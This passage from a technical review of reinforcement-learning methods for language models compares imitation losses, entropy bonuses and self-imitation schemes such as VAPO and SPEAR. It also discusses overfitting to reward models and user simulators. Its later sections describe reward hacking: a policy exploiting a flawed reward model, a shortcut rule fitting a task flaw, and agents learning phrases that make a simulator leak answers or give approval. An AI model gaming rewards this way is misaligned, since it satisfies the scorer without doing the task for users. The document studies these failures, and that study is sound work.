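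Henderson and colleagues added a supervised model that estimated how much data supported each action in each situation. The combined policy avoided actions with too little support and maximised reward among the rest. With simulated users, it beat both pure reinforcement learning and pure supervised learning, and scored 10% higher than the average of the original systems. The supervised part worked much like a KL penalty towards the data, so the improvement came from limiting the policy's choices, not from varying them more.

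The design also avoided overfitting to a simulator during training, because the policy learned only from conversations with people. However, the simulated users in the test came from a different part of the same collection and probably shared many of its patterns. In related work, the same researchers found that their automatic scores correlated strongly with how often real users completed their tasks, which offers some reassurance.

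### Imitation as an added loss

*VAPO*, a training method from ByteDance, adds imitation to PPO to learn as much as possible from the few correct answers sampled on hard problems. It averages an extra likelihood loss over all the tokens in the current batch's correct answers and gives this loss a coefficient of 0.1.

Because of this averaging, each success counts for more when successes are rare. At the first update on a batch, the extra loss acts like adding $0.1/f$ to the advantage of every token in a correct answer, where $f$ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that belong to correct answers. The added amount is 0.2 when half the tokens belong to correct answers and 2 when only 5% do.

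The full method scored 60% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 54% without the imitation loss. The score is an average over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, so the gain is nearly two more problems solved per pass through the test. Three runs of the full method all peaked between 60% and 61%, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the gain. Raising the upper clipping limit mattered more, since the score fell to 46% without it.

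Late in training, VAPO had lower entropy than DAPO, a method without the imitation loss. VAPO's developers thought the lower entropy made training more stable and did little harm to the final score. But they measured mean accuracy rather than pass@k, the measure most likely to reveal a loss of variety. The two methods also differ in many other ways, so the imitation loss may not be what lowered the entropy.

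*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) had less success when it rebuilt VAPO, including the imitation loss, for Qwen3-4B. The model improved quickly, but its entropy fell fast and progress stopped after about 200 steps. A simpler baseline that kept only VAPO's way of computing advantages did better. Since the baseline dropped several parts at once, the imitation loss is only one possible cause of the problem.

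In *Probing to Refine*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer several follow-up questions about a problem, such as whether a conclusion would still hold if "all" became "most", before answering the original question. The reward depends on the final answer. An added loss trains the models to imitate the reasoning of a teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the follow-up questions that passed a quality filter. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets.

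| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gemma-7B-it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 46.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| Reinforcement learning + imitation | 71.5% | 43.5% |
| Supervised stage, then reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 58.9% |
| Supervised stage, then reinforcement learning + imitation | 81.2% | 61.8% |

Without a supervised stage, the imitation loss prevented most of a collapse, but both models still ended up worse than before training. After a supervised stage on the teacher's answers, the loss helped only a little. The gains in the table are 1.1 and 2.9 points, but averaging the eight individual scores gives 0.9 and 1.6. The supervised stage had presumably already taught the models most of what they could learn from the imitation loss.

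The choice of weight can matter as much as the choice of data. In their main method, Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model review each turn of a student model's own episodes. The student learned to write a critique and the corrected action on wrong turns, and to imitate its own action, with a smaller weight, on correct ones. The next table shows success on the customer service tasks for different values of that smaller weight.

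| Weight on own correct turns | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 53.2% |
| 0.01 | 45.8% | 53.0% |
| 0.1 | 46.6% | 60.3% |
| 0.5 | 39.4% | 54.7% |

According to the researchers, with a weight of 0.5, copying what the student already does outweighs the corrections. With a weight of zero, the student trains only on its mistakes and gets worse at the ordinary turns that make up most of an episode. The test had 60 tasks with 16 attempts each, so a difference of seven points corresponds to about four tasks. The training was also purely supervised, and the best weight could differ if training included a reinforcement learning objective, which already rewards correct turns.

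### Learning only from successes or only from failures

Ordinary policy-gradient training reinforces correct answers and penalises wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Positive-only training raises the probability of the model's own correct answers, so it is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Negative-only training lowers the probability of the model's wrong answers.

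In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 7,500 competition problems, with eight answers per problem, and tested with 256 attempts per question. Pass@1 equals mean accuracy.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
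| Positive only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Negative only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, positive weight 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, positive-only training raised mean accuracy by 11 points, but the model did worse than before training when given four or more attempts per problem. The model's entropy on test problems dropped fast, while negative-only training kept entropy near its original level. The AIME results are less certain because the test has 30 problems, so a single problem changes pass@256 by 3.3 points.

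The contrast was starker in a second model, Qwen3-4B. Zhu and colleagues trained it with its built-in reasoning mode switched off to see which training signal would restore that ability. Negative-only training reached 94.0% on MATH and GRPO 93.9%, close to the model's 94.5% with reasoning switched on. Positive-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on two of the three benchmarks, because it reinforced the short style of answer the model was already giving instead of restoring its reasoning.

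The usual explanation is that reinforcing a sampled token lowers the probability of all others, including other correct ones, while penalising a token redistributes its probability among the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, whereas positive-only training keeps reinforcing answers to problems the model has already mastered.

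This cannot be the full explanation. Imitating all of a model's fresh samples equally causes no change on average, so raising the correct ones and lowering the wrong ones must have the same average effect on the logits. The difference has to come from departures from this ideal case, such as when a few samples miss most of the correct alternatives or several updates reuse the same batch. Clipping can also contribute, because the upper limit lowers entropy and applies only to successes, while the lower limit keeps entropy up and applies only to failures.

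The loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse is another reason the distribution sharpens. It contains each token's probability instead of its logarithm, which makes the push stronger for likely tokens, even when every answer is correct and there is nothing to learn. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, for example, positive-only training under this loss raises the first logit by 0.11 times the step size and lowers the others by 0.07 and 0.04 times the step size.

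Other experiments found similar effects on entropy but differed on how well negative-only training works. Jin and colleagues also found that positive-only training reduced pass@64 and that negative-only training kept entropy high. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the same entropy pattern, but negative-only training only matched the pass@32 of DAPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Training on only one kind of sample harmed reasoning, and reward on the training problems grew more slowly with negative-only training. In *EAPO* (2026), which covers open-ended questions, entropy again fell with positive-only training and stayed higher with negative-only training, but reward improved faster with negative-only training.

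The last row of the table seems to conflict with *VAPO*. Zhu and colleagues did best after cutting the weight on correct answers to a tenth, while *VAPO* improved its results by giving correct answers extra weight. The difficulty of the problems may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues' model could already solve 63% of MATH problems on a single attempt, so correct answers were plentiful and reinforcing them mostly taught the model what it already knew. *VAPO*'s imitation loss was meant for problems where correct answers are rare. The advantage of reducing the weight on correct answers also appears mainly in pass@k, which *VAPO* did not report.

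### When imitating successes fails

Ding and Do (2026), in *NeutronGym*, found little benefit from imitation in a multi-turn task where agents set the dimensions of instruments for neutron experiments and a physics simulator scores the result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own successful episodes in four runs.

| Training data | Task | After imitation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turns of successful episodes | Neutron guide | 31.3% | 40.3%, untrained model |
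| Passing turns only | Neutron guide | 52.3% | 52.3%, one fixed action |
| Passing turns only | Scattering instrument | 27.0% | 31.0%, untrained model |
| Passing turns only, harder targets | Scattering instrument | 1.0% | 8.3%, untrained model |

Three runs made the model worse. In the other, it scored exactly the same as a rule that always submits one design. This would fit a policy that had collapsed to a single answer, but Ding and Do don't report which designs the model submitted, so the equal scores could be a coincidence. The early version of the task was also faulty, because one fixed design solved half of all cases.

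Ding and Do's explanation is that the successful turns selected for training come from situations the model could already handle, and a move that works there can be wrong elsewhere. Their GRPO runs also trained on turns from failed episodes, and on a repaired guide task they raised the same model's success rate from 11.3% to 76.7%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the imitation runs used the older tasks, at a time when the environment mislabelled part of its feedback to the agent. Ding and Do did not repeat the imitation runs after correcting the label.

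Reinforcement learning was also vulnerable to shortcuts. On an intermediate version of the guide task, GRPO reached 98.7%, but a rule that copied two numbers from the prompt reached 96.3%. Both methods can fit a flaw in the task, and only a comparison with simple rules like this one reveals it.

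## Training with both terms at once

An entropy bonus spreads probability across answers whether or not they are correct, while imitating a model's own successful answers usually narrows its output. Using both can offset these problems, but only if the imitated answers include correct ones that the model now rarely gives.

### A three-answer example

Suppose a model answers a prompt in one of three ways. Answers A and B are right and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The table shows how strongly each term raises or lowers each answer's logit, before the term is multiplied by its coefficient.

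| Term | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +0.018 | +0.002 | −0.020 |
| Entropy bonus | −0.24 | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Imitating fresh samples, weighted by reward | +0.018 | +0.002 | −0.020 |
| Imitating A and B equally often | −0.40 | +0.42 | −0.02 |

A and B have the same advantage, +0.02, but the reward pushes A up 11 times as hard because the policy gradient multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability. The entropy bonus favours B, but it also raises C.

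Imitating fresh samples in proportion to their reward repeats the reward gradient, up to scale, because 92% of the successful samples are A. Imitating A and B equally often is the only option in the table that restores B without raising C. It needs a set of recorded answers without duplicates. Such a set is hard to build for long text because two solutions that use the same method rarely match word for word.

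The model must also have written B at least once. At B's current probability, eight samples include it 49% of the time. Once that probability has dropped to 0.001, they include it less than 1% of the time, which is a reason to store right answers early.

Which effect is larger depends on the coefficients. At an entropy coefficient of 0.001, the bonus lowers A's logit by only 0.0002, while the reward raises it by 0.018. If A and B keep their proportions, the two effects on A balance only when C's probability has fallen to about 0.0002. This may explain why, in *EEPO* (2025), entropy collapsed within a few training steps despite a bonus of that size. Imitating A and B equally with a coefficient of 0.1 reverses the narrowing. Together with the reward, it changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.022, +0.044 and −0.022.

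The two added terms also have to suit each other. Consider a position where the recorded answers always use the same token, and leave the reward aside. With an imitation coefficient $\lambda$ and an entropy coefficient $\alpha$, training settles where every other token has probability

$$p = e^{-H-\lambda/\alpha}.$$

If there are 150,000 other tokens, they together get 24% of the probability when the imitation coefficient $\lambda$ is ten times the entropy coefficient $\alpha$, but only 0.03% when it is twenty times $\alpha$. With an imitation coefficient of 0.1, halving the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.005 would therefore be enough to keep the entropy bonus from spoiling the imitation.

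Even a harmless entropy bonus may not help. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added an entropy term to ordinary supervised imitation. Token entropy rose, but pass@32 did not improve. Imitating fixed answers involves no new attempts and no reward, so the training has no signal that separates useful variety from noise.

### How SPEAR works

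SPEAR, the self-imitation method in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, trains agents that use tools over many turns. Entropy can collapse in these agents, but it can also grow without limit, because tool outputs and error messages keep putting the model in unfamiliar situations. SPEAR uses self-imitation to counter the growth and several other measures, none of them an entropy bonus, to counter the collapse.

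The Tencent team first tried plain self-imitation on Qwen2.5-32B, which was learning to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The model overfitted the few successes in its buffer, its entropy collapsed, and exploration did not recover. It was still bad at using the interpreter, so imitation locked in its early habits before it could learn better ones.

SPEAR changes this procedure in four places, the first of which is the buffer. It collects episodes that scored above their group's average until it holds 2,048, which takes two or three training steps. The policy then trains on these episodes alongside fresh ones, and SPEAR empties the buffer, so the stored episodes are only a few steps old. The paper does not mention removing duplicates. In the three-answer example, such a buffer would contain mostly A, so it would do little to bring back B.

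Next, SPEAR recalculates the advantage. An episode that beat its group some steps ago may be ordinary for the current policy. With $R$ as the episode's reward, the new advantage is

$$\tilde A = R - \text{median of recent group averages},$$

and SPEAR drops the episode if this is not positive. Success earns 1 and failure −1, plus smaller rewards for correct formatting and tool use. Leaving those aside, a stored success has an advantage of 1.5 when the median is −0.5 and 0.5 when the median is 0.5. Imitation therefore weakens as the policy improves. It stops altogether once more than half of the recent groups succeed on every attempt.

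As a side effect of the smaller rewards, a failed episode can also enter the buffer if it scored better than the others in its group, for instance by making more tool calls.

A schedule brings imitation in gradually. At training step $t$, its coefficient is

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\cos(\pi t/T)\big)$$

until step $T$, and 1 from then on. That gives 0.15 a quarter of the way through and 0.5 halfway. The team set $T$ to 100 steps for ALFWorld, 200 for WebShop and 300 for mathematics, where 300 steps was the whole run.

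SPEAR limits the loss of entropy by applying Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov to the imitated episodes. SPEAR leaves out 2% of each episode's tokens, chosen at random from those with high covariance. It also keeps PPO's clipping on the imitated tokens.

A separate reward for tool calls encourages exploration. Each valid call earns 0.1, up to a total of 1, and a second schedule reduces this reward to zero over 200 steps. Without the reward, the model ran into so many coding errors that it stopped using code and reasoned in text. When the reward stayed constant, the model made so many calls that it had no room left for its final answer. The reward acts like an entropy bonus early in training, but it encourages one useful kind of behaviour instead of any unlikely token.

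### Which part earns the gain

The table shows the effect of adding self-imitation to a base algorithm and then adding the tool-call reward, which completes SPEAR. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps. Dr.BoT is the team's improved baseline, which removes GRPO's KL penalty, raises the upper clipping limit to 28% and filters out uninformative samples. The AIME scores are averages over 30 attempts per problem, with up to about 32,000 tokens per answer.

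| Test | Model and base algorithm | Base | With self-imitation | Full SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 72.8% | 77.3% | 88.9% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 86.1% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6% | – | 85.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 56.8% | 74.2% | 77.5% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 67.4% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
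| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 66.1% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 75.2% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-32B, Dr.BoT | 67.2% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B, Dr.BoT | 55.1% | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-32B, Dr.BoT | 82.5% | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B, Dr.BoT | 77.3% | 78.2% | 80.5% |

The table omits one ALFWorld result. The published scores for the 7B model with GRPO and self-imitation are identical to those for the 1.5B model with GiGPO and self-imitation on all six task types, so one row is probably a copying error.

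On WebShop, self-imitation produced almost all of the gain, adding 12 to 17 points, while the tool-call reward changed the result by between −3.7 and +3.3. The tool-call reward mattered more on AIME. Over eight comparisons, including four with shorter answers, self-imitation raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 point, and adding the tool-call reward raised it by a further 2.6. Self-imitation alone lowered the score in all four AIME 2024 comparisons and raised it in all four for AIME 2025. The team suspects that imitating episodes with many tool calls made interactions longer and training less stable.

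The team notes that the 1.5B and 7B models initially succeeded in fewer than 15% of episodes, so each stored success was very informative, as on the hard problems in *VAPO*.

SPEAR's advantage is smaller over Dr.BoT, a stronger baseline than GRPO. With the 7B model, SPEAR gained 7.6 points over GRPO on ALFWorld and 18.5 on WebShop, but only 1.4 and 4.3 over the GRPO version of Dr.BoT. The 1.5B model still gained 8.6 and 13.9 points over Dr.BoT, so the method seems most useful for small models.

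SPEAR also raised a small vision-language model's success rate on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to 86.7%, from 67.1% under GRPO. On seven sets of questions that require a search engine, it beat the earlier method Search-R1 by about two points on average with both a 7B and a 14B model.

The ablations test self-imitation only as a whole, so they do not show how much its schedule or covariance clipping contributes to these scores. However, the team varied some settings one at a time for the 7B model on WebShop. Performance rose then fell as the buffer grew, and recalculated advantages worked better than the originals. Leaving out too many high-covariance tokens weakened the imitation.

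Self-imitation adds an estimated 10–25% to the computation, but the team did not compare SPEAR with a baseline given the same number of extra updates on fresh episodes. They also did not report pass@k, so the higher success rates are not evidence that SPEAR preserves different ways of solving a problem.

### Other combined systems

In an early example, *Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Feedback in Communication*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a Llama-7B agent with all three parts of the combined objective: PPO, an entropy term and a likelihood loss on recorded conversations. The agent learned partly by talking to other models, including GPT-4, which was used in training but not in the tests. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, GPT-4 gave advice. On GSM8K, it acted as a teacher, correcting the agent's answer and then posing a similar problem.

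| Task | Imitation only | Combined, practising alone | Combined, practising with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77% | 90% | – |
| HotpotQA | 28.2% | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| GSM8K | 37.7% | 39.6% | 41.3% |

On ALFWorld, more training on previously collected data helped only a little. Training on new attempts raised the success rate above 80%, and adding the PPO loss, which lets the model learn from failures too, made the success rate rise faster and further. The experiment does not isolate the entropy term, so how much that term contributed is unknown.

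In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used entropy to set the strength of imitation instead of rewarding entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The loss on those solutions has weight $0.5\,e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the model's entropy, and the loss on the model's own correct answers has weight $0.1\,e^{H}$. At an entropy of 1 nat, the weights are 0.18 and 0.27. Near zero entropy they are 0.5 and 0.1, so as entropy falls, the model learns more from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and less from its own.

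With both terms, accuracy averaged 59.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for GRPO and 54.5% for supervised training followed by GRPO. Entropy also stayed steadier than under plain reinforcement learning. Fixing the weight on the model's own answers at 1 reduced accuracy to 56.2%, and fixing the weight on the outside solutions at 1 reduced it to 55.1%.

Fu and colleagues see this as evidence for adapting the weights to entropy, but it may only show that a weight of 1 is too large. The weight on outside solutions never exceeds 0.5, and the weight on the model's own answers reaches 1 only at an entropy of 2.3 nats. Constant weights of 0.5 and 0.1 would have been a better comparison.

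*MIMESIS* (2026) added distillation, rather than reward-weighted imitation, to GRPO. It trained agents against a purpose-built user simulator that writes down the user's thoughts before speaking. The method turns those thoughts and the user's later replies into advice about what the agent should have done, and an added loss trains the agent on this advice token by token. When deployed, the agent sees only the conversation. This training improved on GRPO alone. Combining an entropy bonus with reward-weighted imitation against a simulated user appears to be untested.

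### Choosing the settings

The best time to introduce imitation depends on where the answers come from. A stronger model's solutions are good from the start, so the model can imitate them before reinforcement learning. In an early experiment by Fu and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone reached 49.4% accuracy. Adding supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions raised this to 52.5% when it came before reinforcement learning, but reduced it to 37.4% when it came afterwards. Training on the solutions afterwards made entropy jump and accuracy fall sharply because they were far from what the model had learned to write.

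A model's first successes are less reliable, so self-imitation should come in later. The SPEAR paper suggests first trying a warm-up as long as the whole run, then shortening it if the task allows.

Developers can also alternate between the two kinds of training. *ZeroHero* (2026) interrupts PPO at set intervals to imitate a teacher's responses. During these phases, the model learns the teacher's language around each action, while an extra loss keeps its choice of actions close to that of a frozen copy of the current policy. This imitation is not weighted by reward, but the same extra loss could be added to imitation that is.

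A coefficient near 0.1 is a reasonable start for imitating the model's own successes. *VAPO* and Zhu and colleagues both used that value successfully, and *SRFT* stays close to it when entropy is low. In *EAPO*, performance on open-ended questions fell steadily as the weight on good answers increased. SPEAR uses a coefficient of 1, but its imitation term has less effect than that suggests because the recalculated advantage shrinks as the policy improves and SPEAR imitates only at every second or third step.

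A larger buffer does not always add useful variety. SPEAR recommends a buffer that holds two to four times as many episodes as a training batch, because older episodes fit the current policy badly. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) handles age and usefulness separately. Its buffer for GRPO stores whole groups with both right and wrong answers, so the policy relearns from failures as well as successes.

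Their method ranks groups by headroom, the average room left for improvement. A token in a right answer contributes 1 minus its probability, and a token in a wrong answer contributes its probability. If the three answers in the example were single tokens, A would contribute 0.10, B 0.92 and C 0.02. A group with six As, one B and one C would then score 0.19, compared with 0.09 for seven As and one C. Ranking by headroom therefore brings back rare successes without searching for duplicates. The method also skips any group whose token probabilities have changed too much since the model generated it.

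On mathematics, this selection beat both ordinary replay and GRPO with more fresh samples. Entropy also began to collapse later than in the GRPO run at similar training scores. With a search engine, average accuracy was nearly the same as with ordinary replay (35.8% and 35.5%), but accuracy on the best of 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 46.2% to 48.8%.

Entropy is the first metric to watch during training because the effect of a fixed entropy coefficient depends on the data, as *Magistral* showed. *EAPO* builds this check into the loss by using the ratio of current to starting entropy to balance good and bad answers. Entropy alone cannot distinguish a revived B from a revived C, but pass@k on held-out problems and the number of distinct successful methods in the buffer can. For agents, the number of tool calls per episode gives an early warning that the policy is imitating long episodes rather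 than good ones.

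## Tests of overfitting to reward models, training problems and simulators

A model with high entropy can still overfit. It can write varied answers that all exploit the same error in a reward model, or find many ways to get the same hint from a simulated user.

In tests that changed the scorer, the problems or the user, an entropy bonus did not protect summarisation models from a flawed reward model. It does seem to have helped a model trained on a single mathematics problem. There is a theoretical argument for reward-weighted imitation, and one related test used unseen simulators. The clearest reductions in simulator overfitting came from changing the simulator rather than the loss.

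### An entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty. They trained three open Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise online posts. A reward model scored the summaries during training. Afterwards, GPT-4o-mini compared them with reference summaries as an independent measure of quality.

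At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, models of all three sizes quickly overoptimised, whatever the entropy coefficient. A well-tuned KL penalty worked at this learning rate. Reducing the rate to $10^{-7}$ made training stable for the smallest and largest models, and the smallest then wrote better summaries than before reinforcement learning. But it did about as well with no entropy bonus, so the improvement came from the lower learning rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised with all six entropy coefficients tested, even at low learning rates, and never improved on its starting point.

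Entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in the ones that overoptimised, so a developer who watched only for entropy collapse would have mistaken the failing runs for healthy ones.

The KL penalty protects better than the entropy bonus, as the best policy under each shows. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores a flawed summary one point above a good one, and the reference model makes the flawed summary $e^{20}$ (about 500 million) times less likely than the good one. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of the flawed summary by only $e^{10}$, so the good one is still about 22,000 times more likely under the best policy. With an entropy coefficient of 0.1 and no KL penalty, the flawed one is about 22,000 times more likely. A larger entropy coefficient brings these odds closer to even but never reverses them, because the bonus does not depend on which text is sensible.

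The KL penalty also pushes the policy back more strongly as it moves away from the reference. An entropy bonus does not, because it increases as the policy assigns its own text a lower probability. In the entropy runs, the change from one update to the next kept growing. Tighter clipping did not solve this. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimised with a clipping range of 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.2.

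To check whether the entropy term contributed to the failures, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, so that the reward favoured low entropy. This prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model at the learning rate where the bonus had failed. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, small coefficients stalled learning and larger ones led to overoptimisation again. Rising entropy therefore seems to contribute to overoptimisation in the smallest model, but rewarding low entropy is not a general solution.

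These results come from one summarisation task with one run per setting, so it is hard to interpret why, oddly, the middle-sized model did worst. A second attempt on a dialogue dataset failed because the researchers could not reproduce the baselines. The experiment also replaced the KL penalty, so it does not show that adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty increases overoptimisation.

### Imitation as protection against reward errors

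An imitation loss can carry the information that an entropy bonus lacks. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), Liu, Lu and colleagues derived such a loss from caution about the reward model. Many reward functions fit the same human comparisons about equally well but disagree about answers unlike any in the data. A cautious developer would choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these functions:

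$$\max_\pi \min_R\; \eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + L(R).$$

Here $L(R)$ is the error of reward function $R$ on the human comparisons, and $\eta$ sets how cautious the objective is. The baseline $\pi_{\text{base}}$ produces answers of known quality, such as the ones people preferred. The objective subtracts their reward because only differences in reward are meaningful.

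Under suitable conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter, so one can first find the best policy for each reward function. That policy satisfies $R(y) = \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the large brackets cancels $Z$ and leaves, up to a constant,

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[\log\pi(y)].$$

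This is an ordinary supervised loss on the baseline answers, and the full objective adds $\eta$ times this loss to a loss on preference pairs. A reward function that gives a very high score to some strange answer would move probability away from the baseline answers, which would increase the supervised loss.

The argument applies to offline training on preference pairs, with all baseline answers weighted equally. Reward-weighted imitation provides the same protection only if its answers or weights come from a source other than the flawed reward model. Suppose a policy imitates its own summaries with exponential weights at a temperature of 0.5, and the reward model mistakenly scores a flawed summary one point above a good one that the policy writes equally often. The flawed summary gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much weight, so the imitation loss reinforces the reward model's mistake.

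SimPO, a method that trains on preference pairs without a reference model, offers indirect evidence that fixed data can stabilise training. Çağatan and Akgün showed that, with two practical adjustments, its loss follows from the same maximum-entropy objective that failed in their experiments. SimPO still performs well, which they attribute partly to its fixed dataset. It also omits the imitation term used in CPO, a closely related earlier method, so explicit imitation is not always necessary when the answers are fixed. However, offline methods can also overoptimise, so fixed data do not guarantee stability.

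A direct test would train policies against a learned reward model, with and without imitation of human answers, and have people judge the results. Tan and colleagues' imitation loss prevented most of a collapse, but their reward depended on the final answer, not on a learned model of human preferences.

### Training on one problem

Overfitting to problems is easy to observe when the training set contains only one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight answers per copy. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, close to the 75.2% reached after training on 1,209 problems that included this one.

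Before step 100, the model was already solving its single training problem almost every time, but its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. When the model was trained on a single geometry problem instead, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation.

Overfitting eventually appeared, but only on the training problem. After about 1,400 steps, the model's answers to that problem mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. At step 1,860, the model still scored 74% on MATH500, and its answers to test problems remained readable.

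The researchers switched terms in the loss on and off to find out which produced the gains. The table gives each run's best score on each benchmark.

| Terms in the loss | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Reward | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Reward + entropy | 75.6% | 17.1% |
| Reward + weight decay + KL | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Reward + weight decay + KL + entropy | 74.8% | 17.5% |
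| Same, with three times the entropy coefficient | 73.6% | 15.4% |
| Entropy only | 63.4% | 8.8% |

The KL penalty and weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at each update, made little difference. The entropy term, with a coefficient of 0.001, raised MATH500 accuracy by about four points. Its effect was clearest late in training, as test accuracy hardly improved after step 150 without it. It raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 added another 0.8.

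A likely reason is that the bonus still changes the policy when all eight answers to a problem are right and the reward gives no signal. The model then makes occasional mistakes, so the rewards differ again and it can keep learning from that problem even though it has already mastered it.

The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests, because each score is the best of many saved versions of the model. The run with no loss terms should have left the model unchanged, yet its best score was 3.8 points above the untrained model's, which is as large as the entropy term's advantage over reward alone. An untrained model's score may fluctuate more than a trained model's because it often fails to finish an answer, but repeating the comparison with several runs would be valuable.

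Much of the improvement also came from learning to present an answer properly. Before training, the model responded to one test problem by repeating the word "Highlight" without giving an answer. Training on the geometry problem raised MATH500 accuracy by 37.6 points, from 36.0% to 73.6%. In the later conference version, Wang and colleagues report that only 8.6 of these points go beyond format corrections. For the six-benchmark average, 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained do.

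This makes the result for entropy alone less surprising. With the geometry problem, correcting the format accounts for a rise from 36.0% to 65.0% on MATH500, and training on entropy alone reached 63.4%. The bonus may have helped the model escape repetitive text, in which each next token is highly predictable, without teaching it any mathematics.

Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 48.0% to 52.0% after training on the sail problem but fell to 42.2% after training on the 1,209 problems. Learning a false answer to the sail problem was worse than receiving no reward. MATH500 accuracy reached only 57.0% when the researchers changed the problem's answer to the wrong value 4, compared with 64.4% when they changed it to a wrong value that the model could never guess and so was never rewarded for.

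Training on a single problem helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct much less, raising its accuracy on MATH500 from 40.8% to 45.8%. The tests measured mean accuracy, which does not show whether the model kept a variety of solutions. When Jin and colleagues trained on fewer problems, pass@64 fell even though mean accuracy held up.

### How an agent learns a simulator's habits

A customer service agent earns its reward by completing the task. If a simulator happens to reveal a booking number whenever the agent writes "just to confirm", conversations with that phrase succeed more often, and training makes the phrase more likely. The agent gets the same reward for this trick as for a skill that would also work with people.

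Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, write that language models that simulate users often accept wrong answers and reveal the correct answer too early. For example, a person would reject a badly edited document and ask for a revision, but an agreeable simulator may praise it. The agent then learns to seek approval instead of editing well.

Small differences between a simulator and a person can add up over a conversation. Suppose the probabilities of the simulator's next message differ from a real user's by a total of $\delta$ at every turn, and the reward per turn is at most 1. For a fixed policy and a conversation of $H$ turns, their theorem then gives

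$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le \delta\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2},$$

where $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ are the total rewards with real and simulated users. With $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 0.15 for five turns and 0.55 for ten. The gap can grow quadratically because an unusual reply early on changes everything that follows.

This is an upper limit, and the actual gap may be much smaller. But the formula holds for a fixed policy, and reinforcement learning changes the policy. It steers conversations towards situations where the simulator is more generous than a person, so $\delta$ can grow during training.

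### Changing the simulator

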